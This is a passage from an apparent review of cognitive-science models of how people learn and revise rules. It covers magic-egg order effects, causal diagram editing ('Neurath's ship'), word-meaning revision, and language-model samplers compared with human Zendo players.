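The fixed grammar, known as the rational rules model, is the Bayesian rule learner that cannot store parts. It matches people well except in the deconstruct order, where even the similarity model beats it. That group, about a fifth of the participants, accounts for more than half of the plain adaptor grammar's lead over the fixed grammar. The fixed grammar matches people poorly there because it finds the true rule in either order, and most people did not.

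The fixed grammar succeeded partly because Zhao and colleagues let it build rules up to 40 levels deep and drew 100,000 of them, whereas the adaptor grammars searched two levels at most. The researchers reasoned that a fixed grammar under the tighter limit could never reach the true rule, which would make the comparison pointless. The two models differ in both storage and search. The comparison rules out a fixed grammar with ample search, but a fixed grammar with an intermediate limit, or one that revises its previous rule, has not been tested on these data.

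The reprocessing version fit best with two rounds of search and a preference for shallow rules so strong that it tried the deeper level only about once in 400 searches. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that people search very little. Their supplement gives the fit for all 55 combinations of settings they tried. Every one beats the fixed grammar, so the main result does not depend on the choice of settings. The estimate of how little people search is less certain. Moving the preference one step either way from its best value lowers the total from 6,638 to 6,283 or 5,898, a jagged pattern that suggests some noise in the simulations. The plain version fits best with five rounds and no preference for shallow rules.

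The adaptor grammars also cannot express "if", so they cannot represent the rule about more stripes than dots or most of the other elaborate guesses that people in the deconstruct order wrote. The models therefore reproduce people's failure to find the true rule, but not what people believed instead or how firmly they kept believing it. The models do not explain that part of the finding, which is closer to anchoring.

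### Looking back at the earlier examples

Participants could scroll up to the first three examples at any time, and the researchers asked them for a rule that explained all six. Someone in the deconstruct order could work out "stripes multiply" from the simple examples, then return to the spotted eggs and finish the rule, putting the lessons into the helpful order on their own. The reprocessing model is meant to capture this.

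The weight that it gives to the original order, θ, largely determines the size of the order effect it predicts. If a learner who takes the lessons in the helpful order scores *A* and one who takes them in the other order scores *B*, the predicted gap between the two groups is

(2θ − 1) × (*A* − *B*)

A gap of 40 points shrinks to 24 when θ is 0.8 and disappears when θ is 0.5. The prediction was a real test because θ came from the other three orders, but the model does not predict how often people look back.

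Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, in *Bootstrapping compositional generalization with cache-and-reuse*, attribute the advantage of reprocessing to the deconstruct group's modest improvement in the second phase, where the plain version predicts none. But that group accounts for only 113 of the 807 points that reprocessing adds, and the gain per person is larger in the combine and flip orders. Reprocessing may fit those groups better because people looked back, or because a mixture of two sets of predictions better matches a varied group of people.

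The supplement gives conflicting counts of how many people each version fits best. The text has 150 for the reprocessing version and 141 for the plain version, while the table has 154 and 227. By the table's counts, the plain version is the best fit for more people, even though the reprocessing version predicts the group better. Recording which examples people viewed, or hiding the first three, would test more directly whether people look back.

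### Do people really store parts?

In the construct order, 79 per cent of the people who worked out that one feature multiplies went on to state the whole rule. This would be expected if they stored the first part and reused it, but people who are good at the first step are probably also good at the second. The comparison between randomly assigned orders is better evidence that the first lesson mattered.

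Even so, a learner could get from "stripes multiply" to the full rule by keeping the old guess and adding "minus spots" to it, without storing anything for general use. Gelpi, Prystawski and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of revision in *Incremental Hypothesis Revision in Causal Reasoning Across Development*. Children and adults first saw evidence for a simple rule, such as that blue blocks activate a machine, and then evidence against it. Some participants could reach the true rule from the first one through a series of small revisions, while for others the true rule was fairly simple but too different from the first to reach that way.

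A stored part should be useful in a new problem, unlike an edited guess. In *Bootstrapping in Geometric Puzzle Solving*, He, Zhao and Bramley trained people on shape puzzles whose best solutions shared an abstract sequence of actions. These people outperformed others who had practised on equally difficult puzzles without the shared sequence, so practice alone does not explain the benefit.

Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) observed this storing directly in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*. Sixty people built a series of patterns from basic shapes and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later use. All but two saved at least one. People used about four operations per pattern, compared with about nine to make one from scratch, and the number they used stayed roughly level as the patterns became more complex.

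The researchers then asked which helpers people saved. An adaptor grammar strengthens parts that have been useful so far. In one of the two experiments, groups of four patterns shared a hidden component that was more useful for later patterns than for those already solved. People's most popular helpers were more useful across the whole series than those chosen by an algorithm that used only past patterns. If people store parts with the next lesson in mind, a model that counts past uses will miss some of what they learn from the order of lessons. However, the researchers pooled the helpers that participants saved most often, and a pooled choice can be better than a typical person's. They also did not build a model that predicts future patterns, so the forward-looking account has not yet been tested in the same way as the competing accounts.

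Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, extended the adaptor grammar to melodies. Their model keeps one stock of parts for the current melody and another that lasts across melodies. This model best described 53 of the 96 people who learned and recalled melodies, while an ordinary adaptor grammar best described 21. The model can also go back and revise earlier parts of its account, within a budget. In simulations, a larger budget improved the performance of every model they tried. This is a more principled way to model looking back than a mixture of two orders, because the budget can differ from person to person.

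Neither of these studies gave the same material to different people in different orders. Zhou and colleagues leave that experiment to future work, and predict that learners who meet the basic parts early will do better later. So far, support for this prediction comes mainly from simulations. *Harmonizing Program Induction with Rate-Distortion Theory* (2024) reports that an adaptor grammar generalised differently when it was trained on melodies in different orders. The researchers ran the model twice on each order to measure chance variation, and found that chance alone could not explain the difference. For people, the egg experiments remain the most direct evidence that a growing stock of concepts makes the order of lessons matter.

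### A missing test of the language-model samplers

None of the language-model-guided samplers seems to have been tested on the egg data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite the egg study but tested their sampler on other tasks, and their evidence that it reproduces garden-pathing comes from the number game.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-3 without a sampler. They described the examples in words and asked it for rules and predictions. It never suggested that a feature multiplies the stick, and one of its answers was that the marks make the egg "more magical". Its predictions fitted people's answers worse than random guessing did. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so this result is little evidence of how a sampler built on a newer one would do.

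A newer language model might be too good at guessing rules to reproduce the order effect. If it proposes "multiply by the stripes, then subtract the spots" as soon as it is given the three spotted eggs, the sampler will have the true rule in either order, as the fixed grammar does. The sampler of Piriyakulkij and colleagues also doesn't build up a stock of parts to reuse. Its prior depends on the length of a rule's description, which doesn't get shorter when the learner has used part of the rule before.

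It could still show an order effect through the current rules in its prompt. After the simple examples, the prompt would contain "multiply by the stripes", and the language model might add to that rule. After the spotted eggs, the prompt would contain a list of complicated rules that failed. Running the sampler on both orders, with and without the current rules in the prompt, would show whether those rules can substitute for a stored concept.

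## Do people edit their old hypothesis or start again?

The egg experiments can't show whether people who found the full rule edited their first guess or worked out a new one from all six examples, because the right answer contains the first guess either way. A better test is whether people keep parts of an old guess that the new evidence doesn't support.

### Odd details that survive

In *Algorithms of Adaptation in Inductive Inference*, Fränken, Theodoropoulos and Bramley looked for such leftovers by comparing people's guesses at a hidden rule before and after they saw more evidence. In the first experiment, people gathered the extra evidence themselves, and in the second they saw evidence that someone else had gathered. The laboratory's summary of the paper describes a third version, in which people saw another learner's predictions instead.

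The second guesses took account of the new evidence but stayed anchored to idiosyncratic elements of the first. This is the most direct evidence of anchoring in people who are actively investigating a rule. If everyone's second guess mentions colour, the evidence they share may point to colour. But shared evidence is a poor explanation when one person's second guess repeats an odd condition from their first that few others thought of.

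The second experiment addresses another possible explanation, that people kept their first guess because they chose tests that suited it. Participants who watched someone else's tests could not influence the evidence this way.

A third explanation is harder to exclude. A person with a lasting preference for colour rules might write two of them without the first influencing the second. Researchers could test this by giving participants a stranger's first guess to revise. If the revisions kept the stranger's odd conditions, the participants' own preferences could not be the reason.

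### Changing one part at a time

Fränken and colleagues explain the anchoring with models in which the learner builds a rule from parts and revises it with a short run of MCMC starting from the old guess. The models differ in what counts as a small change. *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* (Bramley, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates two kinds of change with the magic eggs.

A learner might guess "segments times stripes, plus spots". For the three spotted eggs in the earlier table, this rule gives sticks of 4, 9 and 7 segments, but the actual lengths are 2, 3 and 5. Only the plus sign is wrong. If the rule is drawn as a tree, "plus" is at the top, with "spots" on one branch and "times" on the other. "Segments" and "stripes" are below "times".

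In one kind of change, tree regrowth, the learner picks a part of the rule at random, deletes it along with everything below it, and grows a random replacement. The plus sign is the top part, so to change it the learner must delete the whole rule and find "segments times stripes" again by chance. Bramley, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a simple random generator would produce the true egg rule from scratch once in 31,104 attempts. The learner also has a one-in-five chance of picking the top part, so a regrowth step succeeds about once in 155,000 tries.

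The other kind, which Fränken and colleagues call tree surgery, replaces, adds, removes or splices in one part and leaves the rest unchanged. If the learner picks one of these four operations, one of the five parts and one of the two other arithmetic signs at random, the chance of changing plus to minus is 1 in 40. The new rule fits the eggs much better, so the learner adopts it.

People's revisions looked more like surgery. They often changed something near the top of a rule without touching what lay below, and their successive guesses resembled each other more than regrowth predicts. Short runs of surgery matched the revisions better than regrowth, an idealised Bayesian learner, several simple search strategies and the baselines did. They also matched better than win-stay, lose-sample. That comparison bears most directly on whether people edit or start again, because win-stay, lose-sample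 draws a fresh guess whenever it drops one and so cannot keep part of the old one.

Some of the model's advantage may come from its design, because Fränken and colleagues crafted the surgical changes by hand to allow the kind of revision that regrowth made too difficult. The fit shows that a learner who makes such changes would behave like the participants, but a model designed with that behaviour in mind should fit it well. A stricter test would apply the same small changes to a task that wasn't used to choose them, and the word-learning research below comes close to doing this.

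Bramley, Zhao and colleagues expect people to stick even more closely to their current ideas outside the laboratory. They compare a person's changing beliefs to biological evolution, in which small random variations arise and the useful ones persist. They argue that a large random change to a complex set of beliefs almost always makes it worse, as it does with a complex organism. A person could hardly generate a new world view and compare it with the old one.

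This argument does not settle whether people edit a single small rule or start again. Someone can discard a guess about magic eggs without disturbing their other beliefs, and forming a new one would take little effort. Evidence that people edit rules of this size therefore has to come from experiments.

A learner who only edits, as in ordinary MCMC, also keeps no record of a hypothesis after moving on from it. Bramley, Zhao and colleagues therefore combine local changes with the growing stock of parts from the egg model, so that a learner can edit the current rule and also keep useful pieces of earlier ones. They have not yet fitted this combination to people's successive guesses.

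### A diagram repaired link by link

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their theories to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, one beam at a time, while the other beams keep them afloat. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017) turned this comparison into a model of how people learn what causes what.

Their learner studies a device with a few components, some of which can switch others on, and draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If loops are not allowed, three components permit 25 diagrams, four permit 543 and five permit 29,281. A component with *n* active causes lights up with probability

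1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)ⁿ

where *s* is the strength of a connection and *b* is the chance that a component comes on by itself. With *s* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.1, a component lights 10 per cent of the time without an active cause, 91 per cent with one and 99 per cent with two.

The learner has only one diagram at a time, plus a memory of recent tests. After each test, the learner

1. adds the result to the recent evidence;
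2. picks one pair of components and reconsiders the link between them (an arrow either way or none), taking the rest of the diagram as given;
3. repeats step 2 a few times and then stops;
4. forgets the recent evidence if the diagram has changed.

Suppose a learner has drawn only an arrow from X to Y, then switches X on and sees both Y and Z light up. According to the diagram, Z had only a 10 per cent chance of lighting. If the learner reconsiders the link between X and Z first, an arrow from X to Z gets 82 per cent of the probability among the three options. If the learner starts with the link between Y and Z, an arrow from Y to Z gets 81 per cent.

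Either arrow explains the result, so once the learner has drawn one, the evidence gives little reason to draw the other. Two learners who start with the same diagram and see the same result can therefore end up with different diagrams, depending on which link they looked at first. Changing the diagram also makes them forget the test, so nothing prompts them to go back to it.

Two settings control the search. λ is the average number of links the learner reconsiders after a test, so a small λ keeps the new diagram close to the old one. ω sets how strongly the learner prefers the most probable option. If the three options for a link have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a learner with ω at 1 chooses them in those proportions, while a learner with ω at 6 chooses the first option 95 per cent of the time. At very high values of ω, the learner always takes the best nearby option, which is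 fast but can leave them stuck with a diagram that no single change will improve.

Staying close to the old diagram can be sensible for a learner who has forgotten the evidence behind it, because discarding the diagram would also discard whatever influence that evidence still has. A person might therefore be anchored when judged against all the evidence they have seen, yet be making good use of what they remember.

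### How far people move between guesses

Bramley, Dayan and colleagues tested the model on data from 370 people. Of these, 139 came from an experiment that Bramley published with Lagnado and Speekenbrink in 2015, in which people tested each three-component device 12 times. Another 120, recruited on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, worked on harder problems with three or four components and fewer tests. The last 111 were undergraduates who worked on three-component devices without learning beforehand how reliable the connections were. Everyone redrew or confirmed their diagram after every test.

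People got about 61 per cent of the links right, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, but an exact Bayesian learner would have done better with the same evidence. Their successive diagrams were also much more alike than fresh draws from the exact posterior. The next table gives the average number of links that people and simulated learners changed from one diagram to the next.

| Task | People | Neurath's ship | Win-stay, lose-sample | Fresh draws from the posterior |
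|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three components, 12 tests | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.02 |
| Three components, 6 tests | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.47 |
| Four components, 8 tests | 1.69 | 0.55 | 1.64 | 2.94 |
| Three components, unknown reliability | 1.02 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 1.86 |

For participants in the last row, each diagram disappeared from the screen when the next test began. Other participants in the same experiment could still see their old diagram and changed only 0.73 links on average. Some of the similarity between successive guesses therefore arises because it is easier to leave a visible answer alone. But even people who had to redraw the diagram from scratch changed far fewer links than they would have if they had sampled each new diagram without regard to the old one.

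By these averages, win-stay, lose-sample is the best match to people in every row, but its distribution of change sizes differs from theirs. A learner who either keeps the diagram or redraws it from the posterior makes many changes of zero and many large ones, with fewer in between. In people, the larger the change, the less common it was, which is what a learner who makes local edits would produce.

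Careless answers may have raised the human averages too. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the 79 people who scored reliably above chance changed an average of 0.85 links at a time on the three-component problems, while the rest changed 1.3. The simulated Neurath's ship learners all had the same average search length, whereas a mixture of people who search for shorter and longer times would make more large changes, as the participants did.

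### Which people edit

To compare individuals, the researchers fitted six models to each person's sequence of diagrams. They scored the fit with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each adjustable setting. Lower scores are better.

| Model | How the learner gets the next diagram | Total score | People it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurath's ship | a few edits guided by recent evidence | 93,381 | 85 |
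| Simple endorsement | redraws only the arrows leading from whatever was switched on | 94,326 | 80 |
| Win-stay, lose-sample | keeps the diagram or draws a new one | 97,643 | 102 |
| Random edits | a few edits that ignore the evidence | 101,837 | 70 |
| Exact Bayesian learner | picks a highly probable diagram, with some noise | about 120,700 | 29 |
| Random guessing | any diagram | 149,313 | 4 |

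Neurath's ship has the best total fit, but win-stay, lose-sample fits the most people. Of those 102 people, 56 come from the 2015 experiment, where the problems were easy, and they got 85 per cent of the links right. Someone who finds the right diagram early has little reason to change it, so their answers will look like those of someone who keeps a diagram until surprised. In the two harder experiments, simple endorsement fits 67 people best, Neurath's ship 58 and win-stay, lose-sample 46.

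To check whether their method could identify a known strategy, the researchers also simulated learners who followed each model, then fitted all six models to the results. The method nearly always identified win-stay, lose-sample and usually identified simple endorsement, but it often misclassified Neurath's ship as random edits, including for 70 of the 111 simulated ship learners in the last experiment. Some of the 70 real people in the "random edits" row may therefore have been using the evidence to guide their edits. The reverse error was rare, so 85 is probably an underestimate of how many people followed Neurath's ship.

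Simple endorsement is a serious alternative because it involves no probabilities. After switching on a component, the learner draws arrows from it to everything that lit up and erases its arrows to everything that did not. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, switching on X lights up both Y and Z, so the learner wrongly draws an arrow straight from X to Z. This mistake was common. In the last experiment, 17 of the 111 undergraduates mistook the chain for a device in which all three components were connected.

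This strategy favours recent evidence, since each test overwrites the arrows from the component it tests. Bramley and his colleagues had noticed both tendencies in the 2015 data. People's diagrams stayed close to their previous ones, but when they changed, they fitted the latest results better than earlier results. Early evidence still affected later diagrams, but mainly by shaping the ones before them.

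### Testing one question at a time

People in these experiments chose their own tests, and their choices show how a learner's current guess can affect what they find out. Each test sets every component to on, off or free to vary, so there are 27 possible tests of a three-component device and 81 of a four-component device. An ideal learner would have to consider every possible outcome of every test under every diagram to find the most informative test.

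The Neurath's ship model supposes that people pick the narrow question their recent evidence leaves them least certain about, then choose a good test for it. The question might be whether one particular link exists, what a component can affect, or whether their current diagram does better than one with no links. A test that is excellent for a narrow question may look poor to an observer who considers every diagram.

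Suppose a learner in the chain example wants to know whether X affects Z directly or only through Y. If the learner switches on X and leaves the others free, Z lights 84 per cent of the time in the chain and 98 per cent of the time if there is also a direct arrow, so the test barely distinguishes the two. If the learner also holds Y off, the figures are 10 and 91 per cent. But only someone who has already drawn arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z has a reason to hold Y off. A learner who asks about X and Z before drawing those arrows will see Z light up, draw a direct arrow, and perhaps never run the test that would remove it.

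People's tests were more informative than random ones but less so than those of an ideal learner. People mostly switched on one component and left the others free, and they changed their approach much less than the ideal learner did as evidence accumulated. In the 2015 data, the share of these simple tests fell only from 78 per cent at the start to 73 per cent at the end. People's own diagrams also influenced which components they switched on. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, they switched on a component 49 per cent of the time if their diagram showed it causing something, and 30 per cent if not.

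None of the three kinds of question alone accounts for the pattern. For one device, the undergraduates explained each of their six tests in writing, and they gave about three kinds of reason each, on average. They usually began by asking what one component could affect, then asked about particular links, and toward the end some checked their current diagram. Only five of the 111 gave the same kind of reason every time. Those who had no clear reason scored about 10 out of 21 on the experiment, while those who gave a recognisable reason averaged about 13 to 14.5.

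The tests people choose could lead them to keep an early guess, but a test based on a guess can also count against it, as when someone switches on a supposed cause and the effect does not appear.

### Changing the meaning of a word

The same question arises in word learning, over a longer time. According to the propose-but-verify account, a learner keeps a single meaning until an example contradicts it, then discards it and picks another that fits the new example. Markham, Rabagliati and Bramley (2025), in *An Incremental Program Induction Model of Slow Mapping Words to Meanings*, argue instead that people alter the old meaning bit by bit.

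The researchers taught 200 adults three invented words for relatives, each from a different alien language. Participants saw an alien use each word four times, each time for someone on a family tree. After each use, they selected everyone the word might refer to. Between uses, they memorised pictures of unrelated objects, which made it hard to keep all the examples in mind.

The first word was used four times, three times for aunts and then once for a grandmother. The researchers' exact Bayesian learner ends with "female" as its best guess whether the grandmother comes last or first. Someone who edits their old hypothesis should instead go from "aunt" to "aunt or grandmother" when the grandmother comes last. When the grandmother comes first, that person has no rule about aunts to edit and should end with "female".

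The order of the uses changed people's final answers for all three words, though the effect was weakest for the third. The statistical test detects any difference between the two groups' answers, including one that the editing account would not predict. An earlier pilot by the same researchers, *Slow mapping words as incremental meaning refinement* (2024), did not include the memory task and found only mixed order effects. If people edit an old meaning because they have forgotten the examples behind it, adding the task should strengthen the effect, much as a memory load strengthened anchoring in the late order of the number game. But the 2025 experiment was a refined replication and did not compare people with and without the memory task.

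The researchers fitted their editing model and three simpler models to people's choices. In the editing model, the learner either replaces part of the old meaning with a newly generated part or adds a new condition with "and" or "or".

| Model | Score (lower is better) | People it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the old meaning | 5,593 | 155 |
| Repeating the previous choice | 8,770 | 33 |
| Exact Bayesian learner | 9,508 | 12 |
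| Choosing at random | 72,000 | 0 |

The editing model's advantage over the Bayesian model overstates the evidence that people edit their old hypotheses. The editing model starts from each person's previous selection, while the Bayesian model makes the same prediction for everyone who saw the same examples. Repeating the previous selection also predicts people's answers better than the Bayesian model does, so some of the advantage comes from using that selection. Comparing editing with repeating is more informative because both use it, and editing predicts clearly better because it also accounts for what people do when an example surprises them.

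None of the four models starts again, and Markham and colleagues did not fit propose-but-verify or win-stay, lose-sample. Their results therefore show that people's new answers depend on their old ones, but not that editing explains the data better than replacement. Markham and colleagues suggest that a version of win-stay, lose-sample that searches near the old meaning might do well. Such a learner would keep its current meaning until surprised and then edit it, so the two accounts would be nearly the same.

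The editing model also tended to keep its old meaning too often after a surprising example. The researchers suspect that this is because it scores each new meaning against every example, and most of those still fit the old one. A learner with a worse memory would have fewer old examples to weigh against the surprising one. In the Neurath's ship model, the learner already has this kind of memory, because it forgets the evidence behind each change.

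The model also omits a correction that MCMC needs to converge to the posterior when some changes are more likely to be proposed than their reverse. Markham and colleagues left it out because it was infeasible to calculate. Their learner would therefore not necessarily reach the exact Bayesian answer, even with unlimited search.

### One hypothesis or several

All these editing models hold one hypothesis at a time. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* proposes instead that people consider a small number of hypotheses, which evolve together as evidence arrives. Both accounts predict that a second guess will resemble the first, either because the learner has changed a few parts of a single rule or because the set still contains hypotheses similar to the first guess.

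The accounts differ in whether a learner predicts a result from a single diagram or by averaging over several. In the last causal experiment, the undergraduates used a slider to rate how likely each free component was to light up. Their answers followed their latest diagram (regression coefficient 0.35) more closely than the average over the exact posterior (0.29). The difference was statistically reliable, but the researchers describe the measures as noisy and the effects as small.

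The same people rated their confidence in each link, and their average confidence rose from 0.57 to 0.78 over the tests. They were slightly more likely to change links they felt less sure about, so they knew more than which links they had drawn. This is possible with only one diagram in mind if people judge each link against recent evidence, as in the Neurath's ship model. But a learner who kept several diagrams in mind would also feel unsure about links on which the diagrams disagree.

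The comparison of expectations considered only a single diagram and the full posterior. A learner with five diagrams, four of them nearly identical, would make much the same predictions as a learner with one. The model fits have the same gap, because in the causal experiments the alternatives to the Neurath's ship model used either one diagram or all possible diagrams. The experiments are strong evidence that most people do not act on the full posterior, and good evidence that many people edit their old hypothesis, but they don't show whether people hold one hypothesis or a few.

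Averages across people make it harder to tell whether individuals edit their old hypothesis or start again. In the causal experiments, the average of participants' final diagrams resembled the exact posterior, though each person's sequence of diagrams did not. An average can also make people seem to edit. If half the participants had never changed their four-component diagrams and the other half had drawn new ones from the posterior every time, the average change would have been about 1.5 links, close to the observed 1.7, though nobody would have been making small edits. The same problem could affect an average measure of how much people's second guesses resemble their first, so researchers need to look at the sizes of individual changes, as the causal study did.

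An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by presenting a few examples that favour one rule, then a few that favour a very different one, then a few that favour the first again. A learner with several hypotheses may still have the first rule and can return to it at once, whereas a learner who has edited a single rule has to work back in small steps or think of the first rule afresh. Participants would need to make predictions without writing down a rule, because a written guess would remind them of the rule they had left.

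## Do the models learn as people do from their own experiments?

The people who drew causal diagrams chose their own tests, but their devices had only three or four components. Researchers have compared the language-model-guided sampler with people who ran their own experiments in Zendo, a tabletop game in which a player builds arrangements of blocks to discover a hidden rule. The rule can concern almost anything a person might notice about the blocks.

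### Thirty players and ten rules

Bramley, Rothe and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, moved the game to a screen and recruited 30 people. The blocks were triangles in three colours and three sizes that could stand upright, lie down, touch or rest on one another. Each player tried to work out ten hidden rules, such as "there's a red", "a red is the largest piece" and "some pieces are stacked". For each rule, the player first saw one arrangement, or scene, that obeyed it, then built seven scenes and learned after each one whether it obeyed. A record of all eight results stayed on the screen. The player then saw eight new scenes, four of which obeyed the rule, and clicked the ones they thought did.

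Players judged 66 per cent of the new scenes correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did better on scenes that broke the rule (76 per cent) than on scenes that obeyed it (57 per cent). They did not reliably beat chance on three rules: "nothing is upright", "there is exactly 1 blue" and "all are blue or small".

These percentages imply that the average player clicked about 3.2 of the eight scenes, although four obeyed the rule. Players rejected a scene by not clicking it, so part of the gap between the two kinds of scene may reflect reluctance to click rather than beliefs about the rule.

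Bramley and colleagues compared two ways of generating hypotheses as rules in formal logic. One composes rules at random from a grammar. About 20 per cent of its rules are true of every scene, such as "all cones are red or not red", and 15 per cent contradict themselves. The other starts from a scene that obeyed the hidden rule. It picks a block and one of its features, such as colour, sometimes adds another feature, and then chooses a quantifier that makes the statement true of that scene, such as "there is a red" or "exactly two are red". With 10,000 rules from each, the generator that started from scenes matched people better. But a model that flips a coin for every answer best described 17 of the 30 players, so any fit to these data mostly describes the group rather than individual players.

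### The sampler plays the same game

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* tests LLM-SMC-S, the sampler in which a language model proposes the rules, on the same ten games. The researchers described each scene in words, listing every block's colour, size and orientation, whether it was on the ground, and which blocks it touched. The sampler built seven scenes of its own and then judged the same eight scenes as the players.

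One version used exact rules, so a single contrary result eliminated a rule. The other used fuzzy rules, which a learner takes to hold with some probability. Under a fuzzy rule, the chance that a scene gives a positive result is

δ if the rule covers the scene, and 1 − ε if it does not.

Before any tests, δ averages about 0.7 and ε about 0.9, so a scene that the rule covers has about a 70 per cent chance of a positive result, and any other scene has about a 10 per cent chance. The learner adjusts both values as results come in.

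The next table compares these versions with the batch methods from the same study and with a language model that plays the game alone. A model's score is the total probability it gives to the right answers on the eight scenes. R² is the share of the variation in human accuracy that the model explains, measured over 20 averages, two for each of the ten rules (one for scenes that obey the rule and one for scenes that break it). The log likelihood measures how probable the players' actual answers were under the model, and values closer to zero are better.

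| Player or model | Score out of 8 | R² | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | – | – |
| Coin flips | 4.00 | – | −1,663 |
| Best model from 2018 | 5.6 | – | −1,539 |
| Language model alone | 4.60 | 0.25 | – |
| Batch, fuzzy rules | 4.57 | 0.05 | −1,661 |
| Batch, exact rules | 6.01 | 0.00 | −2,921 |
| Batch, exact rules, with refinement | 6.18 | 0.00 | −3,500 |
| Sampler, exact rules | 6.55 | 0.10 | −5,210 |
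| Sampler, fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 0.57 | −1,479 |

The sampler with exact rules plays best but has the worst log likelihood. With fuzzy rules, it scores about as well as people and fits people's answers best on both measures. Even so, its log likelihood corresponds to a typical probability of only 54 per cent for the answer a player gave, compared with 50 per cent for coin flips.

### Why the better player is the poorer model

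A model of people has to allow for their mistakes. A model that found every rule and gave the right answer a probability of 99 per cent for every scene would score almost 8 out of 8. But players were wrong about a third of the time, and the model would have given each of their wrong answers a probability of 1 per cent. Its log likelihood would be about −3,770, more than twice as far below zero as that of coin flipping. The sampler with exact rules has the same problem, because its surviving rules often agree, which makes its predictions nearly certain.

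Fuzzy rules make the model's predictions less certain even when it has the right rule. A learner sure of the right rule but with δ at 0.7 and ε at 0.9 would score 6.4 out of 8, or slightly more once successful tests had raised δ. Part of the drop from 6.55 to 5.35 therefore comes from this uncertainty, not from the fuzzy sampler finding fewer of the rules.

Fuzzy rules also let a learner keep a hypothesis that a test has contradicted. In the version that Piriyakulkij and colleagues use for Zendo, a rule's prior is proportional to 1/(number of words)². "A blue block" has three words and "a blue block touching a red" has six, so the shorter rule is initially four times as probable. Suppose the learner builds a scene with a single blue block and gets a negative result. A learner with exact rules drops the shorter rule at once. For a fuzzy learner, the result had a 30 per cent chance under the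 shorter rule and a 90 per cent chance under the longer one, so the odds in favour of the shorter rule fall only from 4:1 to 4:3. The fuzzy learner still slightly prefers the shorter rule, and a second such failure would put the longer rule ahead.

A player who keeps a simple idea after a counterexample would behave in much the same way. But the odds depend on how many tests failed, not when, so this is not an order effect.

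The log likelihoods do not show that people believe in fuzzy rules, because a player could hold an exact rule and sometimes misapply it, misjudge whether two blocks touch, or click the wrong scene. The 2018 models assume exact rules and fit the amount of noise in the answers. Their best log likelihood was −1,539, much closer to the fuzzy sampler's than to that of any exact version in the 2024 study. Running the new sampler with exact rules and the same kind of answer noise would distinguish fuzzy beliefs from errors in answering.

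Some of the model's resemblance to people also comes from its noise settings. If a fuzzy learner puts even odds on its rule covering a scene, it gives the scene a 40 per cent chance of obeying (halfway between 70 and 10), and people clicked 40 per cent of the scenes. The researchers tried giving δ and ε the same prior but found that different priors made the model more like people, so the model's tendency to do better on rule-breaking scenes is partly a design choice.

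The likelihood alone establishes little, because a model could match the fuzzy sampler's without any information about which rules people find hard. A predictor that has the answer key and assumes that players get 57 per cent of the obeying scenes right and 76 per cent of the others, whatever the rule, would have a log likelihood of about −1,480, the same as the sampler's. Still, the sampler did this without the answer key or a formal fit to the players' answers, which is an achievement.

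The differences between rules are better evidence. For some rules, people did better on scenes that obeyed the rule, and for others on scenes that broke it. The fuzzy sampler predicted the direction of almost all these differences, and the other models did not. An overall reluctance to click cannot explain why the direction changes from rule to rule. The R² of 0.57 measures this more detailed match, but it is based on only 20 points. If those points are independent, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

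The batch method with fuzzy rules explained only 5 per cent of the variation, so fuzzy rules were not enough on their own. The researchers conclude that people also update their beliefs online, one result at a time. But the batch and online methods also differed in other ways. The researchers limited the fuzzy batch method to 30 distinct rules to keep the calculation manageable, and only the online sampler began with a prompt that asked for simple rules.

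That prompt bans negative rules and rules that count blocks. This may also improve the match more directly, because players did not reliably beat chance on "nothing is upright" or "there is exactly 1 blue". The sampler can reach some rules of these kinds later by revising simpler ones, but it starts from the kinds of ideas that people found easiest.

### A rule that the grammar could not express

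The formal language of the 2018 study cannot express the rule "the majority of blocks are red". The researchers recruited 20 people from their department to play one game with this rule. People and the fuzzy sampler each learned it 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

This shows that both people and a model working in English can produce rules outside a hand-built language. Formal languages could still be suitable, since a researcher could add a symbol for "more than half", but with English nobody has to anticipate which symbols people will need. The match in success rates is weak evidence that people and the model share a learning process, because 7 successes among 20 people are compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 55 per cent.

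### More hypotheses, then a worse match

The researchers also varied the compute budget. After each result, the sampler called the language model one, five or ten times, and each call produced 15 rules. The sampler matched people best with five calls.

They explain this by people's limited mental resources. A learner that considers too few rules misses ones that people would think of, while one that considers too many finds rules that people would miss and so outperforms them.

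The scores do not clearly support the second half of this explanation. The fuzzy sampler scored 5.11 with one call, 5.35 with five and 5.28 with ten, and the last two are within the margin of error of each other. If ten calls had made the sampler too good, its score should have risen further above the human score of 5.26, but it moved slightly closer. Any real loss of fit must therefore come from which scenes the sampler gets wrong, not how many. With only three budgets, the fewest that can form an inverted U, a small chance difference at one of them could also create or remove the pattern.

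The best budget is also large for a model of human thought. Five calls produce 75 rules after each result, or up to 600 in a game with eight results. Players took about 34 minutes over ten games, including building and judging scenes, so a player who did nothing but think up a rule every half second to a second could consider 200 to 400 per game. For the list functions, the sampler matched people with only five proposals per example. A budget that measured a human capacity should not vary this much between tasks without a reason.

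### What the 2026 study adds

Piriyakulkij and colleagues returned to Zendo in 2026 as part of a broader argument that one method can model many kinds of learning. They report that their model, like people, is more accurate on scenes that break the rule, and that a language model alone does not reproduce this. They also report that their model predicts the players' answers better than the custom model from 2018, but that the fit eventually gets worse as the budget grows.

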